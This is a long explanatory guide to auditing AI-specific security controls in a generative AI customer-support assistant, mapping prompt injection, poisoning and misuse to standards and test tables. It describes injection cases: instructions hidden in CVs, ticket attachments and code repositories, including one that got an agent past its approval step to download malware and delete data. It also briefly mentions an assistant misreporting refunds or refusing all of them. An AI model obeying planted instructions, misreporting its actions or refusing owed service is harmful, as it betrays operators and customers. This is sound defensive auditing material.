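# Auditing AI-Specific Security Controls in Generative AI Applications: From Threats to Tests and Evidence

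## What an audit of a generative AI application examines

A generative AI application is software built around a model that produces text, images or code in response to input. Auditing one means systematically gathering evidence about it, weighing that evidence and reporting the result to the people who depend on it. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) defines auditing in general in roughly the same way. A security audit focuses on controls, the measures meant to reduce a risk.

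The example throughout is an invented retailer whose customer-support assistant answers questions, looks up orders and can issue refunds. The assistant runs on a model that the retailer rents from another company. The retailer says it has protected the assistant against prompt injection, the use of planted instructions to make a model disregard its operator's instructions. To support this claim, it might produce a security policy, a supplier's brochure, a screenshot of a filter switched on, and the results of a test in which every attack failed. Each of these is evidence of something, but none is enough to show that the claim is true.

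A lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that an assistant's security controls work. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a new edition of its list of the main risks in applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although recorded incidents remain relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). If few companies have recorded an incident, having none hardly distinguishes a well-defended assistant from one that nobody has yet attacked or one whose owner did not notice an attack.

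### The path of a request

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. This message is the user input. If the application has an input filter, the filter checks the message for signs of an attack. The application then adds its system instructions, the standing text that describes the assistant's job and the conditions for a refund. Next, in the retrieval step, the application fetches stored documents relevant to the request, in this case the returns policy and the customer's earlier support tickets, and adds them to the model's input. The model receives all of this as a single text and generates a continuation.

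The continuation may be a reply or a request to use a tool, such as the refund function. A tool gateway should sit between the model and its tools. This is ordinary software that decides whether to allow the action. It might check that the order belongs to this customer and that the amount is under a limit. The tool's result goes back into the model's input, so one customer request can lead to several tool calls before the model replies. Output checks then scan the reply for things it should not contain, such as another customer's address. Logs record what happened along the way.

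The auditor draws this path for the real application early in the audit. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, part of an open guide to AI security, recommends tracing the flow of data, instructions and actions, listing what sits at each step, and assigning every item an owner or supplier. Financial auditors do a similar exercise, called a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin to the company's records.

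A diagram of the application can reveal inputs that everyone had overlooked. The model receives the customer's question along with text selected by the retrieval step, which the customer doesn't see. Strangers may have written some of that text. The search index is also a concern because it rarely enforces the access permissions of the source systems.

The same guide corrects a common mistake: "The model is not the system." Even if a model withstands most attacks, the gateway behind it may pay out any sum requested. A much weaker model can do the retailer little financial harm if the gateway is strict. So a good security score for the model, even one the supplier measured honestly, shows only part of how secure the assistant is.

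### Where the threats enter

Prompt injection can enter at two points on the path. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions intended to override the operator's. For example, a customer might tell the assistant that the refund limit no longer applies. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are hidden in material that the application reads. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. An attacker could similarly hide an instruction for the refund assistant in a support ticket or an attached receipt.

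Poisoning happens before the request arrives. Someone plants or alters training data, stored documents, the assistant's saved memory or the model files so that the application later misbehaves. For example, a person who can edit the retailer's help pages could change the returns period from 30 days to 300. The assistant would then fetch the page, apply the altered policy and refund a purchase from last winter. A filter that looks for instructions to the model would miss the change because the page contains none.

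Sources differ on where poisoning ends and indirect injection begins. The taxonomy of AI attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), associates poisoning with control over training data or the model, and treats tampering with documents fetched at run time as a route to indirect injection. OWASP AI Exchange lists poisoning of the document store as a separate threat, and this broader usage suits an audit better. Under either classification, the auditor has to find out who can write to the store.

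NIST describes misuse as a deliberate attempt to get round the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. A legitimate user can do this without tampering with the system. For example, a customer might get the assistant to write convincing refund notices in the retailer's name, then send them to strangers to defraud them. No tool runs, so the gateway cannot block the attack, and any control has to act on the input, in the model, on the output or through the logs. The customer may well use direct prompt injection as the method, in which case the same attack is both injection and misuse.

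### Design, operation and four ways of finding out

An auditor can borrow procedures from financial auditing. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, governs audits of companies' controls over financial reporting. It doesn't cover AI, but its terms apply well to AI controls. A control has design effectiveness if it would reduce the risk enough when working as intended, and operating effectiveness if it did work as intended throughout the period under audit.

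If the retailer's input filter recognises nearly every attack, it is well designed. But if an engineer switched it off during a release in March and nobody switched it back on until April, it did not operate effectively. A filter that recognises only a handful of phrases is poorly designed, even if it runs on every message all year.

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry (asking), observation (watching), inspection (examining records and settings) and reperformance (carrying out the control independently). It says inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective.

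For the filter, for example, the auditor first asks the engineer in charge, who says that it screens every customer message and that the supplier updates it monthly. The auditor learns who owns the filter, what it is for and how it should work, but not whether the engineer's claims are true. A vague answer can also be informative, for instance if nobody can say who is allowed to change the filter's sensitivity.

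Next, the auditor watches the engineer submit an attack, which the filter blocks. This shows only that the filter exists and that it blocked one attack that the company chose, with an auditor present.

Inspection reveals much more. The settings may show that the filter covers the web chat but not the email channel, or that it checks what customers type but not retrieved documents. They may also show what happens when the filter times out. OWASP AI Exchange warns about systems that continue without a check when a component fails, since an attacker can cause the failure deliberately. Change records and logs for the whole period would expose the gap in March. But a log of blocked messages lists only the attacks that the filter recognised, not those that got through, so a long log could come from a good filter or from a poor one under heavy attack.

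To measure what the filter misses, the auditor has to send attacks through the application as customers use it and see whether it issues a refund it should not. Of the four procedures, only this kind of reperformance measures those misses directly. A test in October covers only the October version of the assistant and the attacks the auditor thought to try, so the auditor still needs the change records to say anything about the spring.

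The financial audit model's approach to judging a control's *design* fits some AI controls poorly. PCAOB considers a walkthrough that combines inquiry, observation and inspection ordinarily sufficient for this purpose. That is reasonable when a person can read the control and see what it would do, as with a rule requiring two signatures on every payment above a threshold. But many input filters are trained models with no readable rule, and an auditor cannot learn from documentation which attacks they would miss. The auditor therefore needs to test such a filter with attacks even to judge its design. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) take this approach in their guidance on keeping instructions separate from data. Under that guidance, the auditor interviews the control's owners, obtains a complete inventory of the application's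 AI features and inspects a sample of them, which includes trying to break the separation.

### Why a password rule is easier

PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry less risk than those that depend on an individual, provided that the company's general IT controls are sound. An input filter and the model behind it are both automated, but an auditor cannot infer the result of the next trial from the last one. A rule that passwords must have at least twelve characters does allow that inference. The auditor reads the setting, tries a password of eleven characters and sees the system reject it. Unless someone changes the software, the system will reject the next eleven-character password as well.

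Testing these applications is difficult partly because their outputs vary. A model builds its answer from tokens (words or pieces of words), and applications commonly let it choose each one partly at random. The same attack on the same assistant can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. A test therefore produces a rate, rather than the yes or no of the password test, and that rate applies only to the conditions of the test. OWASP AI Exchange states that evaluation "characterizes behaviour; it does not prove correctness", and advises recording the model version, configuration, test data and assumed threat with every result.

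A deeper problem is that the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. NIST traces many of the weaknesses in these applications to both arriving through the same channel, and compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C agrees that the two are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous. SQL injection can be properly fixed because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so prompt injection may never have a fix of that kind, and he warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" it.

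If he is right, and the argument from how models work is strong, some audit criteria need careful reading. The Cloud Security Alliance's control calls for mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data and system instructions. No current application could pass if the auditor took this literally. An auditor can only judge how far a mechanism reduces the confusion and what limits the damage when it fails. David C would put most of the effort into those limits, in ordinary software outside the model. The refund assistant's gateway is such software, so the auditor can request a refund above the limit and expect the same refusal every time, as with the password.

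Attackers also adapt. They can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, so they can look for wording that a filter of known phrases doesn't block, and a filter that passes a test made up of last year's attacks may fail against this year's. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents, which are applications that, like the refund assistant, act through tools. An attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works, as David C points out, so a run of failed tool requests in the logs may be an early sign of one.

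Finally, the model may belong to another company. The retailer is the application provider, and the company that trained the model is the model provider. The auditor will probably not be able to examine the model provider's training data or internal tests. The retailer may also be unable to prevent updates to the model, and a small change to a model, a prompt or a document source can invalidate earlier evidence. OWASP AI Exchange still makes a customer that rents a model responsible for the security of its prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring. Where only the supplier can operate a control, the customer should require the supplier to do so and check the evidence it provides.

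### Governance, model and application

This division of labour underlies the three layers of audit that Mökander and colleagues proposed in 2024, building on *Auditing large language models* (2023), which Mökander also co-wrote. Governance audits would examine how a model provider organises its work, including its procedures and lines of accountability. Model audits would test the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular use. Application audits would examine the products built on the model and continue after release. Auditors would share results between layers, so that an application auditor could check whether a developer had respected the limitations found in the model audit.

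Everything that follows concerns the application layer, but with a different emphasis from theirs. They focused mainly on whether an application is lawful and how it affects people, and treated robustness against attack as a matter for a model audit. A model audit is not enough for the refund assistant, because the gateway, the help pages and the filter's settings are all the retailer's, and testing the model alone would cover none of them. An auditor also needs more access than they proposed. They thought that being able to send requests to the application, sometimes with sight of its input data, would usually be enough. That allows an auditor to attack the application from outside, but to find out what happened in March, the auditor also needs the settings, the change records and the logs.

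## Choosing the standard to audit against

If an auditor sends a hundred attacks through the refund assistant and three produce a refund, the audit criteria determine whether that counts as a pass. These criteria are the requirements the auditor judges the application against. The retailer and the auditor have to agree on them before testing starts, and most will come from a published standard.

A standard can supply up to five things: a list of threats, so that the auditor doesn't miss one; control text, which states what the organisation must do; audit steps for checking that it does so; the evidence to expect; and a pass mark. Standards differ a good deal in which of these they include.

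The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that works on cloud and AI security, publishes the AI Controls Matrix and released auditing guidelines for version 1.1 in June 2026. OWASP publishes the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), the AI Testing Guide and the Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications, the list of risks mentioned earlier. In 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. NIST is planning overlays that adapt controls from SP 800-53, its general security catalogue, to particular uses of AI.

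| Source | Threats | Control text | Audit steps | Expected evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Named within controls | Yes | Yes, by role | For many controls | None; professional judgement |
| AISVS 1.0 | In its wiki | 191 requirements | In its wiki | In its wiki | Three levels, but no general success rate |
| AI Testing Guide | One per test | Advice on fixes | Yes, as test procedures | Responses that reveal a weakness | No general success rate |
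| Top 10 (2026) | Ten, ranked | General advice | No | No | No |
| AIUC-1 | Six risk domains | More than 50 controls | An audit plus AIUC's own tests | Code, settings, logs, policies | A decision to certify |
| NIST overlays | Generative overlay not issued | – | – | – | – |

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Matrix covers much more than attacks on models, including audit policy, application security, logging, model security and incident response. Each control is worded the same for every role in the supply chain, but the audit steps are separate for each role.

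The audit steps for the first control, A&A-01, vary with the organisation's role. The control requires an organisation to have audit policies and keep them current. For an application provider, the auditor checks that routine penetration tests include the AI features. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* directs the auditor to check that the policies cover automated model updates and retraining, while its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* directs the auditor to look for audit requirements in vendor contracts.

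The auditor therefore has to determine the organisation's role first. The retailer is an application provider, but if it fine-tuned the rented model by training it further on its own support chats, it would also be responsible for securing that training. The steps under some controls, such as MDS-01 on training pipelines, would then change.

The guidelines are strongest on populations, the complete sets of items from which an auditor samples. Under AIS-13, which covers running tools in isolation, the auditor obtains an inventory of every AI tool and plugin, then compares it with other records such as interface documentation and architecture diagrams. An engineer at the retailer might list the order lookup but forget an old function that issues store credit. The comparison could reveal the omission because the function would still appear in the interface documentation.

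### OWASP's three documents

AISVS is the most precise of the sources about technical controls. It has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and OWASP wrote each one so that a person can verify it. OWASP states that AISVS is not a governance or risk management framework, so an auditor who wants to examine the retailer's remediation plans or supplier checks will also need the Matrix.

Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. The refund assistant talks to customers, reads their orders and pays out money, so Level 2 is the natural target. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems.

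The requirements in Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that matter most for an assistant with tools include human approval for high-impact actions, authorisation at the moment of each action, limits on how long an agent can run, and a way to stop it. A separate chapter covers the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting models to tools. It calls for screening tool output for indirect prompt injection before it reaches the model. A retailer that connects its order system by another method faces the same risk, so the auditor should keep this test even if the chapter doesn't apply.

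A companion wiki gives the threat behind each requirement, the audit steps and the evidence to collect. It also notes where tools are immature or research questions are open, which helps an auditor judge what to expect. If no mature tool exists for a requirement, the lack of one in the retailer's systems is weak evidence that the retailer has been careless.

Requirement numbers can differ between versions of the standard. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a commentary written before the release of version 1.0, cites requirement 2.1.1 on prompt injection using the draft's numbering. An auditor who copied that number into a report could be citing the wrong requirement. OWASP has locked the text of version 1.0 and is working on version 1.01. It recommends including the version in every reference, as in v1.0-C9.4.3.

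The AI Testing Guide, published by OWASP in November 2025, is a collection of procedures for testing the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. It is useful once the auditor knows what to require, but a failed test is a breach only if the agreed criteria include that test.

The Top 10 helps when the auditor starts listing threats. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, leaks of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. The next three are risks from suppliers, poisoned data or models, and runaway use of resources. The last four are misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in embeddings (the numbers that represent text for searching) and careless handling of the model's output.

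Excessive agency means giving an application more power to act than its job requires, such as a refund function with no upper limit. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says this edition of its list draws on thousands of real incidents. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that excessive agency is where expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly. Prompt injection's first place is based more on expert opinion than on incidents. An auditor with little time therefore has good reason to check the refund function's permissions early.

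The list also has no category named for deliberate misuse by a legitimate user, such as the customer with the fraudulent refund notices. An auditor who built the tests from the ten headings alone could cover injection and poisoning thoroughly but never test for this kind of misuse.

### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

Unlike the other sources, AIUC-1 leads to a certificate. *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process from the viewpoint of Schellman, a firm that carries out the audits. The parties first decide which agents to assess. AIUC then looks for gaps in the company's controls and helps close them. Next, it tests the agents in production for problems such as prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agents conform. Most organisations finish in four to eight weeks.

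Testing has to continue after that. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements to appoint third parties to test the system for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest too.

The evidence behind a certificate can be strong. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. Sensiba sells these audits, but such records are certainly better evidence than a policy document. However, Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some controls in the Safety and Society domains, and Sigman says the Society domain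 includes guardrails against misuse. An auditor who wants to rely on a certificate as evidence of those guardrails should therefore ask what tests, if any, support them.

Scope is the larger problem. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what to certify, including which tools and data flows. The retailer could certify the assistant for web chat but not for email, where it might issue the same refunds without an input filter.

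Buying a certified agent raises a similar difficulty. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certification to its public registry of assured providers in June. Ada sells customer-service agents, and the alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* describes the certification as covering a specific AI system or product. A shop that buys such an agent would connect it to its own help pages, order system and refund rules. The certificate is no evidence about these unless the audit report names them, and it doesn't cover a tool that the shop adds the following month.

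Critics have asked whether AIUC is independent enough, since it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which take payment from the companies they rate and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. According to Sigman, AIUC also helps companies fix their gaps before it tests them, which adds to the concern. The accredited auditor may not offset this much, because BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls, which leaves the attack tests to AIUC.

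AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses on certified agents. That is fair, but only where AIUC has insured the agent and the policy covers the harm. AIUC would lose nothing if the assistant revealed a customer's address and nobody made a claim.

A certificate therefore gives the retailer's auditor useful evidence about a component the retailer buys. The auditor can test that component less if the report identifies the version and tools the retailer uses, but should still test the refund path directly.

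### NIST has not issued a generative AI overlay

Many organisations already use SP 800-53, so an overlay for generative AI would be convenient for them, but none exists yet. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), listed a generative assistant overlay only as a proposed use case when NIST last updated it on 20 October 2026.

NIST had hoped to issue a draft of the first overlay early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for discussion, but the outline covered predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. NIST (2026) plans to include that material in two later reports. The overlays will be optional.

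NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) are the same unfinished project. NIST renamed it after an executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". If a supplier claims compliance with NIST's generative AI overlay, the auditor should ask to see the document.

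### Checking the audit steps against the control

Ready-made audit steps save time, but an auditor has to check that they test the control they are listed under. In one clear case in the Matrix, they don't.

Control MDS-03 requires an organisation to have processes for documenting its models, to approve and communicate them, and to keep the documentation up to date. But the six audit steps in the guidelines for application providers are all about cryptographic signatures. They include examining how the organisation verifies a model's signature before deployment and when the application loads the model, and what it does when verification fails. The same six steps appear word for word under MDS-09, which covers model signing, so this is probably a copying error.

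A signature shows who issued a model file and that nobody has changed it since. A supplier could sign a model correctly and still provide documentation for last year's version, or none at all. An auditor who followed the steps under MDS-03 would test signing twice and collect no evidence about the documentation, which is the control's actual subject.

The retailer rents its model over the internet and never loads a model file, so the auditor might reasonably decide that signature checks don't apply. If the auditor then marked MDS-03 "not applicable", the audit would also skip the documentation, which the retailer depends on to learn the model's known weaknesses. A full audit would still cover some of that documentation through steps in MDS-04 and MDS-05, but an audit that sampled only MDS-03 would miss it entirely.

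The remedy is to write new steps from the control text. For the retailer, the auditor could:

- find the procedure for keeping model documentation, and who approved it;
- compare the model version in the documentation with the version in the assistant's settings;
- take the last model change from the change records and see whether anyone updated the documentation afterwards;
- ask the engineers who set the refund rules whether they have seen the supplier's list of known limitations, and what they did about it.

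The working papers should record that the auditor replaced the published steps and explain why. Otherwise, a reviewer who compares the file with the guidelines will think the auditor skipped something.

The same guidelines also contain less obvious mismatches. AIS-05 requires a security testing strategy that includes criteria for accepting new systems, upgrades and new versions. Its six audit steps cover the existence of the strategy, automation, the threats tested, the tracking of results, fixes and alignment with standards, but none covers the acceptance criteria. A retailer could therefore pass every step without having decided which test results would stop a release.

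The steps can also require more than the control does. LOG-15 requires organisations to log and monitor inputs so that others can audit and report on how people use the model. Under one of its steps, the auditor must ensure that the logs feed dashboards for product improvement. A retailer that logs and monitors inputs but never uses the logs to improve its product meets the control as written, so a finding against it would be hard to defend.

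The auditor can catch all three problems by listing each separate requirement in the control text and writing beside it the test step that would produce evidence about it. The auditor should then add a step for any requirement that lacks one, and either remove steps that match no requirement or label them in the test plan as optional advice.

### How well a control has to work

Even when the steps match the control, these standards seldom specify how well it has to work, which is a serious weakness. Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 of AISVS is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A retailer that replaced its assistant's credentials once every ten years would have a defined schedule. AIS-09 of the Matrix, which covers input validation, requires the auditor to verify the "effectiveness" of the monitoring but gives no way to measure it. AIUC-1 is more specific about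 how often to test, but Sigman gives no rate of successful attacks above which an agent would fail.

AISVS levels don't solve this problem, because moving from Level 1 to Level 2 adds requirements but doesn't set a limit on the share of attacks that a filter can miss.

Two auditors could truthfully report that two assistants both have input validation, even if one assistant resists all but one attack in a thousand and the other gives way to one in five. A control can also be present and fail completely against one kind of attack. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* describes a case from March 2026 involving an AI agent from the data company Snowflake. The agent had a human approval step for risky commands, and an auditor who checked only whether that step existed would have recorded that it did. But researchers at PromptArmor found that instructions hidden in a code repository could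 get past it, because the software that checked commands didn't look inside nested commands. The agent could then download malware, steal data and delete database tables. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw.

Still, there are good reasons for a standard to leave the acceptable attack success rate to the risk owner, the person in the organisation who answers for the loss. The same rate can lead to very different losses. If the retailer's gateway caps refunds at £50, a hundred successful attacks cost at most £5,000. Without the cap, a single attack could cost more than that. One limit for every organisation would either endanger patients who rely on a hospital's assistant or make a shop's assistant needlessly expensive.

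A universal pass mark would also be hard to define. A success rate depends on the attacks in the test, so a standard that set a rate would have to specify the attacks too. Developers could then tune their filters to that list, and the list would soon be out of date. OWASP avoids the problem by leaving risk assessment out of AISVS and having organisations choose a level according to their own risk.

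These reasons are convincing for controls whose results vary, such as the input filter, but much weaker for ordinary software. A standard could reasonably require a tool gateway to refuse every refund above its limit, because a single failure would show a fault.

A risk owner who sets the tolerable rate may prefer a generous one. The auditor shouldn't set it instead, because the auditor would then be judging the retailer against their own appetite for risk. But the auditor can insist that a tolerable rate exists, that the person accountable for refund losses has approved it, and that the reasons for it are written down. Setting the rate is a statistical question as well as a commercial one.

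The Matrix gives the auditor grounds to insist on acceptance criteria. AIS-05 requires them, although its audit steps omit them, so a retailer that has none fails the control whatever the attacks achieve. The auditor can raise that finding before testing begins, and should ask for the rate by then too, because a rate chosen afterwards will tend to be just above whatever the test found.

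## Turning threats into a table of tests

After agreeing the criteria, the auditor has a list of requirements and probably a list of threats, but no tests to run yet. In the master's thesis *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar (2026) writes of OWASP's Top 10 that "a taxonomy is not a testing tool". The auditor needs a table in which each row links a threat to a control and to a test of that control.

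The retailer and its figures are invented. Its support assistant reads help articles and customer tickets, and may refund up to $50 without approval. A person decides on larger refunds. The company assumes that 1,000 malicious tickets arrive each month, and it accepts at most $1,000 a month in wrongful refunds. If every malicious ticket led to a $50 refund, the company would lose $50,000 a month.

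### Listing what needs a test

The auditor first draws a boundary around everything that can change what the assistant reads or does. For the retailer, that includes the chat page, the email channel, the ticket system, the help centre and the tool its editors write in, the search index, the gateway, the order system and the payment system. The model runs on its provider's computers, outside the boundary, but the connection to it and the settings sent with each request are inside. A boundary around the chat page alone would leave out the editors' tool, where someone would alter the returns policy.

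The auditor next lists every input path, tool and data store inside the boundary. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of its AI Exchange guide, counts tool output as an external input, along with retrieved documents and what users type. For example, an order lookup might return a delivery note in which a customer could have typed anything.

Caches, which store earlier answers or search results for reuse, are easy to forget. The Cloud Security Alliance covers them in a separate control, AIS-14. A cached answer about one customer's order could reach another customer, and a cached copy of a help article could stay in use after an editor corrected the original.

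The tool list should include the permissions behind each tool. Under AIS-11, the auditor requests a list of the interfaces that each agent can call and the actions it may take. The auditor may find, for instance, that the refund function limits refunds to $50 but its account in the payment system can pay out $5,000.

The auditor then checks these lists against other records, which could reveal omissions like the forgotten store-credit function. Three comparisons help:

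- The code shows every place where the application sends text to a model. The engineer may have listed the chat and email assistants but forgotten a job that summarises the day's tickets for managers.
- API records show which functions the application called during the period. They can reveal a tool that someone connected outside the normal release process.
- Product documents show what the company has promised its customers. If the retailer's website invites them to send a photo of the damage, the assistant may read images, which can contain written instructions.

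The alliance's steps for AIS-15 include marketing materials and release notes among the documents to compare. No single source is enough, because the code may contain functions that nobody has switched on, and a month of API records will miss a job that runs once a quarter.

A large company may have too many AI features to test them all. Under the alliance's guidelines, the auditor ranks the features by risk and then tests a sample. The ranking uses factors such as how freely users can type, which other systems a feature connects to and how many people use it. The refund assistant has few enough inputs and tools that the auditor can test every input and tool.

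### Writing scenarios and assigning controls

A threat scenario states who the attacker is, how they get in and what they gain. An auditor can find scenarios methodically by pairing each input with each tool and asking whether the input could make the assistant misuse the tool. For example, a ticket attachment could make the assistant issue an improper refund. The auditor can strike out pairs that could do no harm, but should record why.

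An auditor doing this exercise finds injection and poisoning more easily than misuse, because a customer can misuse the assistant by sending ordinary requests to a tool that works as designed. The auditor should therefore also consider what a signed-in customer could do by using each tool a hundred times.

Each scenario needs at least one control, and each control needs someone to operate it. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAFE-AI*, a framework from the US non-profit MITRE, that controls on AI services are typically hybrid, meaning that the supplier operates one part and the customer operates the rest. They want the parties to settle exactly who does what.

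Resistance to planted instructions, for example, depends on both the model provider, which trains the model to ignore them, and the retailer, which writes the system instructions and decides which text the model sees. If the table has only one row for this control, with the provider as owner, nobody is responsible for the retailer's part. Each part should have its own row, and the provider's row should also name someone at the retailer who has to obtain the provider's evidence.

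### The eight columns

A usable row has eight columns:

- Scenario: who attacks, through which input, and for what gain.
- Harmful outcome: an event that the auditor can recognise in the records.
- Control: the measure that should prevent or limit the outcome.
- How the control could fail: a specific condition under which the control would not work.
- Test: the steps that create this condition and show what happens.
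- Evidence to keep: the records that would let another auditor check the result.
- Pass mark: the result that counts as success, fixed before testing.
- Owner: the person who operates the control and would have to repair it.

The harmful outcome should be a specific event, such as a wrongful refund recorded in the payment ledger. "The assistant is manipulated" is too vague. The assistant's reply is unreliable evidence of this outcome because the assistant might claim to have issued a refund when it hasn't, or issue one without mentioning it. OWASP advises that when an attack aims to trigger an action, checking for the action usually works better than scanning the model's output.

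The fourth column, "how the control could fail", turns a control statement into a test. Suppose the retailer's control statement is "An input filter screens all tickets." Checking the filter's setting shows only whether it is switched on. If the auditor writes in the fourth column that the filter may read a ticket's text but skip its attachments, the test is almost complete. The auditor puts the attack in an attachment, submits the ticket and looks at the ledger. If the auditor writes instead that the filter may recognise attacks only in English, the test uses an attack in another language.

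An entry in this column is good enough if the auditor can create the condition it describes. "The filter may be ineffective" doesn't qualify, because it describes no specific condition to create. Better entries can come from past incidents, interviews with engineers, the supplier's list of known limitations and published research. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) describes 31 classes of weakness in generative AI. Most are fundamentally different from traditional software flaws, so an auditor trained on ordinary software probably wouldn't think of them all.

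### Four rows for the refund assistant

Each column below is one complete row of the retailer's table, turned on its side to make it easier to read.

| | Injection through a ticket | Poisoned help article | Probing for other customers' data | Bulk abuse by one account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A customer hides instructions in a receipt attached to a ticket, to get a refund they are not owed | Someone with an ordinary editor's login changes the returns period from 30 days to 300 | A signed-in customer asks about other people's orders | A customer makes many false claims, each for less than $50 |
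| Harmful outcome | The ledger shows a refund that the returns policy does not allow | The assistant refunds a purchase that is too old | Another customer's details enter the model's input | One account gets more than two refunds in 30 days without a person's approval |
| Control | A filter screens tickets for instructions before the model reads them | An edit enters the search index only after a second person approves it | The gateway limits order lookups and ticket searches to the signed-in customer | The gateway sends an account's third refund request in 30 days to a person |
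| How the control could fail | The filter reads the ticket's text but not its attachments | A bulk import skips the approval step | The gateway takes the customer number from the model's request instead of the login | The gateway counts chat and email refunds separately |
| Test | Submit attacks through the real ticket form, in text and in attachments, many times each | Make an unapproved edit by every route into the index, then search for it | Log in as one test customer and send requests for another's records straight to the gateway | Request refunds from one test account through both channels, singly and then at the same moment |
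| Evidence to keep | Each ticket, the filter's verdict, the gateway's decision and the ledger entry | Edit records, approval records and dated search results | Each request, the login behind it and the full response | Request times, the gateway's count at each decision and the ledger |
| Pass mark | At most 2% of attack tickets lead to a wrongful refund, with an allowance for chance | No unapproved edit appears in the index | No request returns another customer's record | No third refund without approval |
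| Owner | Head of support systems | Help-centre manager | Order-systems lead | Payments lead |

The 2% in the first row comes from the retailer's figures, since $1,000 pays for 20 refunds of $50, and 20 is 2% of 1,000 tickets. The retailer has allotted the whole $1,000 to this row and treats ordinary false claims as a separate cost. The allowance is a monthly total, so if two rows each had a pass mark based on the full $1,000, both could pass while the retailer lost $2,000.

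The other three rows allow no failures, because their controls are fixed rules in ordinary software.

The poisoned article test checks whether a false article can get into the index, and stops before the model is involved. The assistant is supposed to follow the help articles, so if it applies the altered returns period, it is working as intended. OWASP likewise recommends sending a test document through the real import process and confirming that a search finds it before testing how the model responds. Otherwise, a harmless reply might only mean that the search never found the document.

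In the third row, the harm occurs before the assistant tells the customer anything. OWASP takes this strict view of document searches, so a search that returns records the user is not allowed to see fails the test, even if the model then does not use them. Relying on the model's refusal would be a weak defence, because a customer can keep rephrasing the request.

Every row also needs some honest requests. OWASP advises confirming that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them, because otherwise the auditor can't distinguish a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. Honest requests would also catch an assistant that refused every refund, which would pass the first and fourth rows but deny refunds to customers who were owed them.

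### What the published mappings leave out

Several organisations have published tables that link AI threats to controls. These can save the auditor a lot of work on the first few columns, but none of the three below includes tests.

SAFE-AI is the most detailed of them. For each threat, Kressel and colleagues describe the concern, list relevant controls from NIST's SP 800-53 and explain what risk remains. They match indirect prompt injection with six controls, including least privilege, system monitoring and input validation. The remaining risk is that an attacker can plant instructions in any data source nobody controls, which limits how well these measures work.

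Jannawar is much more sceptical about general security catalogues, including SP 800-53, and argues that their assumptions almost entirely fail for applications built on language models. Yet Kressel and colleagues found 100 controls in SP 800-53 that may need attention in AI systems. The two views are closer than they seem. "Input validation" nominally covers prompt injection, but a company could satisfy it with a form that accepts only eight-digit order numbers, which would not stop an instruction hidden in a receipt. The control becomes relevant once the auditor has written down how prompt injection could get past it.

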